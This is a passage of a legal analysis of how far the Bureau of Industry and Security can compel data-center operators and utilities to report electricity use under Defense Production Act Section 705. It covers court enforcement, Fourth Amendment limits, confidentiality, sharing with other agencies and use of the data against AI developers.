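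BIS could ask a data-center operator in a one-time survey how much electricity it used last year, require a total for each facility every quarter, or require a continuous feed of readings sent automatically by the operator's metering system. The survey would produce one number per meter, and the quarterly reports would produce four a year. A feed of fifteen-minute readings would produce 35,040 per meter each year, so a colocation provider with thirty separately metered tenants would send more than a million.

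### Whether a repeated demand is still an industry study

A one-time survey is the easiest request to defend. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations define a survey as a request that supports both the assessment of an industry or technology and "the development of a corresponding study". A comparison of each site's annual electricity use with its contracted capacity would suit the kind of report BIS has written for decades.

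Quarterly totals need more justification. If BIS wanted to see how load had grown, it could ask for the past twelve quarters in one survey, since its standard form already covers three years. To make companies keep reporting, it would have to explain why past data weren't enough. In 2024 it explained in the Federal Register that advances in AI required "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry". The same reasoning could apply to electricity. A large data center can add tens of megawatts within a year, and BIS usually takes at least a year to deliver a report, so its figures could be badly out of date by then. Eight quarters of reports leading to a final assessment would still be recognizable as a study, but reports with no end date would look more like supervision.

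The 2024 proposal is a weak precedent for either. BIS never made it final, and in July 2026 the eCFR listed the survey regulations only through section 702.6, while the proposed section on quarterly reports would have been 702.7. Even a final rule would have been little evidence of BIS's authority if nobody had challenged it in court. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), Justice Jackson wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that an agency doesn't gain a power by exercising it unchallenged, just as it doesn't lose one by leaving it unused.

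BIS would also have to change the rule for when reporting ends. Under the proposal, a company could stop reporting after seven quarters with no covered activity. A working data center uses electricity every quarter, so its operator would never qualify to stop.

The White House budget office's paperwork rules would also limit how often BIS could collect data. The office won't approve a form that companies must file more often than quarterly unless BIS shows a substantial need, and it can approve a form for no more than three years at a time.

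A continuing feed is much harder to fit into Section 705. Subsection (b) of the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* requires a company that supplies a certified copy instead of its original records to do so before the demand's return date. A feed has no single return date, and nobody can certify readings that a meter hasn't taken yet. The provision seems written for a finite set of records. The government could answer that a feed is just a modern way of reporting, and that the President may choose the means of an investigation.

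The feed's purpose would be a bigger problem than its form. Readings that are fifteen minutes old have no obvious use in a study that takes a year to write. The Energy Department might need them if it were allocating electricity under Title I during a severe shortage, to check whether customers were complying. But it would then be enforcing an allocation order rather than studying an industry, and the justification for collecting the readings would end with the order.

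### From refusal to prosecution

A company that objects to a survey should first ask BIS to narrow it. The two companies in *Morton Salt* denied that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had the power to make its demand but never asked it to change the demand, and the Court refused to consider whether the demand was excessive. BIS can exempt a company, or send an incomplete answer back to the company and set a new deadline.

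If the company still refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena for the same answers. The company could then argue that the 2012 delegation order doesn't cover subpoenas for a pure industry study. But BIS may not need a subpoena, because Section 706 lets federal courts enforce any duty that a DPA regulation creates, and BIS's regulations create a duty to answer surveys. In *Wockner v. United States* (1954), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, used Section 706 to enforce an "inspection authorization" against a Seattle car dealer. Officials had issued the authorization, a written demand to inspect records, under Section 705 without a subpoena. The Justice Department could ask a court to enforce a survey on the same basis.

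BIS can't bring either kind of case itself, because Congress put the Attorney General in charge of all litigation under the Act. Justice Department lawyers might hesitate to risk an unfavorable ruling over one utility's monthly totals. If they went ahead with a subpoena, they could apply to the federal court in any district where the company does business, and a national colocation chain would do business in many.

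Court enforcement can be quick. In the 1952 case *In re Bleichfeld Bag & Burlap Co* (Western District of New York), officials of the Office of Price Stabilization, which enforced the price ceilings that the DPA then allowed, wanted to inspect a company's sales invoices. They served an inspection authorization on 8 May and, when the company refused, a subpoena the same day. The judge set a hearing for 19 May. The company argued that officials were fishing for evidence and could get the information from others in the trade, but the judge ordered it to produce the invoices.

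Judges can narrow a demand instead of accepting or rejecting it as a whole. In the Ninth Circuit's *Westside Ford, Inc. v. United States* (1953), price officials had spent about ten days examining another Seattle car dealer's records when they asked to microfilm them. The dealer refused any further inspection. Officials then subpoenaed its records of every new-car sale over some fifteen months and told its president to bring them to their office. The trial judge instead let them inspect and copy the records at the dealership, but barred microfilming. The dealer appealed this narrower order and lost. A judge could likewise reduce a demand for fifteen-minute readings to monthly totals, so BIS wouldn't necessarily lose everything by asking for too much.

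A company that disobeys the judge's order is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it until it complies. That may worry a large utility more than the penalties in Section 705, though the maximum fine is probably higher than the $10,000 stated there. The general federal sentencing law raises the limit for an offense of this grade to $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organization unless Congress expressly exempted the offense. Section 705 contains no such exemption. The higher fine proposed in H.R. 7688 would apply only to Title I.

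Prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was willful. Under BIS's regulations, ignoring the survey is an offense, so prosecutors wouldn't have to wait for a subpoena. Still, a jury might be reluctant to convict a company that had replied promptly, explained its legal objection and offered to obey a court ruling. Prosecution makes more sense against an executive who lies or destroys records.

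Under Section 706(b), a refusal before the sunset remains punishable afterward. *Allen v. Grand Central Aircraft* (1954), a dispute over the DPA's wage controls, supports this rule. The U.S. Supreme Court held that officials could still pursue earlier violations after those controls had ended, relying on a general statute that preserves liability under expired laws.

### How much the price-control cases prove

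The courts in these cases were generous to the government. The judge in *Bleichfeld* accepted an official's undisputed statement that no agency had the invoices. In *Westside Ford*, the official's definition of scope and purpose covered essentially every way a dealer could break the price rules for new cars. The Ninth Circuit found the definition sufficient and held that officials didn't have to show it to the dealer. It thought Congress had required the definition to make officials think before they investigated, not to inform the company. A colocation provider might therefore have trouble getting BIS's internal findings before it had to answer.

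The dealer also argued that officials had no right to copy records, because Section 705 mentions inspecting them but not copying them. The court replied that investigators could hardly memorize long columns of figures. BIS could use that reasoning to defend a demand for an electronic file of past readings, though a permanent connection to a company's meters goes well beyond copying.

However, officials in all three cases were checking whether a business had obeyed price ceilings in force under the DPA, and price regulations required the business to keep at least some of the records. A utility's meter records don't show compliance with such ceilings, and those regulations don't require the utility to keep them. The cases also came half a century before Congress added the sentence on industry studies in 2003. No known decision enforces a demand made solely for such a study, so the cases are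 better evidence of how a court would enforce Section 705 than of what BIS can study.

### The *Morton Salt* test

In *Morton Salt*, the FTC had ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices. A court of appeals upheld the order, and the companies reported that they had complied. About four years later, the FTC demanded detailed new reports to see whether they were still complying, though it had no evidence that they weren't. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the FTC could require the reports.

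Under the Court's test, an agency can compel information from a company if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand isn't too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion alone, or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. It therefore didn't matter whether the FTC was on a "fishing expedition".

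In that passage, the Court was describing agencies charged with enforcing the law, and the FTC had a legal order and could check compliance with it. BIS has no equivalent for AI clusters, so a search for hidden ones would fail the first part of the test however relevant the meter readings were. The passage would be very useful to an official conducting such a search if there were a reporting law to enforce.

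Even a recurring feed of meter data raises few problems of definiteness, because a demand that specifies a meter, an interval and a start date is more precise than most subpoenas. On relevance, a utility is a step or two removed from the AI company under study, but the Bureau of Industry and Security says that a supplier several transactions away from the finished product can still have relevant information. That view is reasonable for supply figures but less persuasive for a record of one tenant's load every fifteen minutes.

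The table assumes that BIS is studying whether electricity supply limits AI computing.

| Demand | Within BIS's authority? | Definite enough? | Reasonably relevant? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time survey of annual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | A court enforces it |
| Quarterly facility totals for a fixed period | Probably | Yes | Yes, for growth and unused capacity | A court probably enforces it |
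| Quarterly facility totals with no end date | Doubtful | Yes | Less clearly as time passes | Uncertain, and a judge might add an end date |
| Continuing feed of interval readings | Probably not | Yes | Only weakly | A court probably refuses it or cuts it back |

The permanent quarterly version is harder to defend because Section 705 doesn't mention a schedule. Congress expressly let the FTC require "annual or special" reports, but Section 705 refers only to "such reports". The plural leaves room for several reports but provides less support for a permanent series.

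The cost of compliance is unlikely to decide whether a court enforces a demand for meter data. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. enforced subpoenas for natural gas producers' data on their reserves. It held that a burden isn't excessive unless it threatens to seriously disrupt a company's normal operations. Most operators could export a year of meter readings without much trouble. An operator would have a stronger objection to connecting its metering system to a government computer, since that could give hackers another way in.

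### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, and courts treat a compelled demand for records as a kind of search. Under *Golden Valley*, a subpoena can satisfy the amendment without a warrant or probable cause if it meets a test like the one in *Morton Salt*. The Court in *Morton Salt* also said that companies "can claim no equality with individuals" in the right to privacy. In a brief opinion, the judge in *Bleichfeld* upheld Section 705 against a Fourth Amendment challenge.

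*Naperville*, the 2018 decision on household meters, is the best authority for a respondent that objects to interval readings. The city's utility recorded household electricity use every fifteen minutes and kept the readings for up to three years. The appeals court held that collecting the data was a search, but a reasonable one because the city wanted the data to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone. The court warned that it might decide differently if the city used shorter intervals or made the data more easily available to the police.

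Data-center readings might reveal when a developer started a long training run or how quickly its business was growing. These are commercial secrets, and courts have long protected the home more than business premises. *Naperville* also concerned a government body collecting data directly from residents, while a colocation provider is a private company measuring its own tenants' use.

The court's warning about the police still matters here because the city won partly on how it planned to use the readings. BIS would have a better defense if it used the readings it collected only for a supply study than if it passed them to investigators.

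In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, five to four, a Los Angeles requirement that hotels show their guest records to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months, and the Court objected that the owner had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing punishment. The Court didn't require a warrant, and suggested that police could use a subpoena, which the owner could challenge first.

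BIS's rules have a similar weakness. A company can ask for an exemption, but BIS itself decides the request, and the deadline keeps running in the meantime. Ignoring the survey can be a crime even if no judge has reviewed the survey. The government could reply that a company has weeks to sue, rather than the minutes a hotel clerk had. That difference helps the government, but *Morton Salt* left open whether a company could go to court first in such a situation. BIS could avoid most of the problem by seeking prosecution only after a company had disobeyed a court order.

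The government might also argue that utilities are too heavily regulated to expect such a review. In *Patel*, however, the Court counted only four industries in that category, including liquor and mining, and refused to add hotels. Electric utilities weren't among the four, and data centers would be harder to add than utilities.

Repeated collection also raises the question of how much data the government can take. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb and a competitor hand over monthly data on all their local listings. The judge thought the law probably violated the Fourth Amendment because it took so much data every month, whether or not the city suspected a particular host. But in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court let the Treasury make banks report large cash transactions as they occurred. Quarterly electricity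 totals for sites above a size threshold resemble the bank reports, while a feed covering every tenant is closer to what the New York law required.

### Passing the data to another agency

Section 705(d) keeps survey answers confidential but lets the President release them if withholding them would harm the national defense. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Under Secretary who heads the bureau now holds that power, so the official in charge of the surveys can also lift their confidentiality. Section 705 doesn't require the Under Secretary to hold a hearing, publish the decision or warn the company.

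It's unclear whether giving a response to another federal agency counts as disclosing it, but the U.S. Code's notes provide a clue. In 1953 Congress added a special rule barring officials from disclosing the files of the Office of Price Stabilization "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for congressional committees and the Justice Department. Congress repealed that rule in 1992 and left the general one in place.

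The government could argue that Congress expressly forbade sharing between agencies elsewhere but didn't do so in the general rule. A respondent could answer that the general rule bans both publishing and disclosing, so "disclosed" must cover something short of publication. The repeal doesn't help either side much, because the price office had closed decades earlier and Congress was probably just removing obsolete provisions.

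The government has the somewhat better argument on sharing data between agencies, because the Paperwork Reduction Act lets agencies share the information they collect if no other law forbids it. Officials at the receiving agency then face the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as those at the agency that collected it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also conducts many studies for other agencies, which have an interest in the results. But its usual practice may be more cautious than the law requires. For its space-industry survey, BIS promised to make data available only in aggregate form. If it made the same promise to data-center operators, it would have trouble justifying giving another agency one site's readings.

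The exception for national defense is broad, but officials would have to apply it to the specific information they want to share. They could plausibly use it to warn the Defense Department that a data center serving a military program was about to run short of power. Sending a utility's whole customer file to every interested agency would be much harder to justify.

### Using the data against an AI developer

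Section 705(d) restricts disclosure but not use, so BIS could try to use survey answers in its other work, including enforcing export controls on AI chips. For example, if a colocation provider's figures showed a tenant drawing 60 megawatts, and BIS suspected that the tenant was secretly running chips for a Chinese company, it could assign the case to its own export investigators, possibly without sending the figures outside the bureau. EIA's confidentiality law is stricter because it limits data to statistical purposes.

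*Morton Salt* supports this. The companies argued that the FTC could use its reporting power only for general economic surveys. The U.S. Supreme Court thought it would be odd to let an agency collect information for one duty but make it ignore that information when carrying out its other duties. But that reasoning depended on the FTC's own statute. Section 705 lets the President collect information only to carry out the DPA, and export controls come from a different law. A developer could argue that using the data for export enforcement defeats that limit. The argument would be strong if BIS had planned the export investigation before it sent the survey, and much weaker if BIS discovered the possible violation during a real study.

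The Bureau of Industry and Security's promises to survey recipients offer only limited protection. On its page about a current survey, the bureau promises that answers won't affect a company's eligibility for government funding, but it doesn't promise to keep those answers from investigators.

Using the readings in court would be harder than using them as a lead. Prosecutors would have to disclose them to the defendant and probably to the public, so they would need the Under Secretary's determination or a court order sealing the readings. They could avoid this by getting the same records from the utility with a grand jury subpoena, which the utility would have little basis for refusing after *Golden Valley*. The confidentiality rule might therefore keep BIS's copy out of the trial but not the utility's.

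The developer would have little control over any of this. Section 705(d) gives the right to request confidentiality to whoever supplies the information, which would be the utility or colocation provider. BIS treats all survey answers as confidential, and the trade-secrets exemption offers some further protection against public-records requests. If the developer learned that BIS was about to release its data, it could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, as companies have done since *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) to stop agencies from releasing their business records. But Section 705 doesn't require BIS or the utility to tell a customer that its electricity use was part of an answer.
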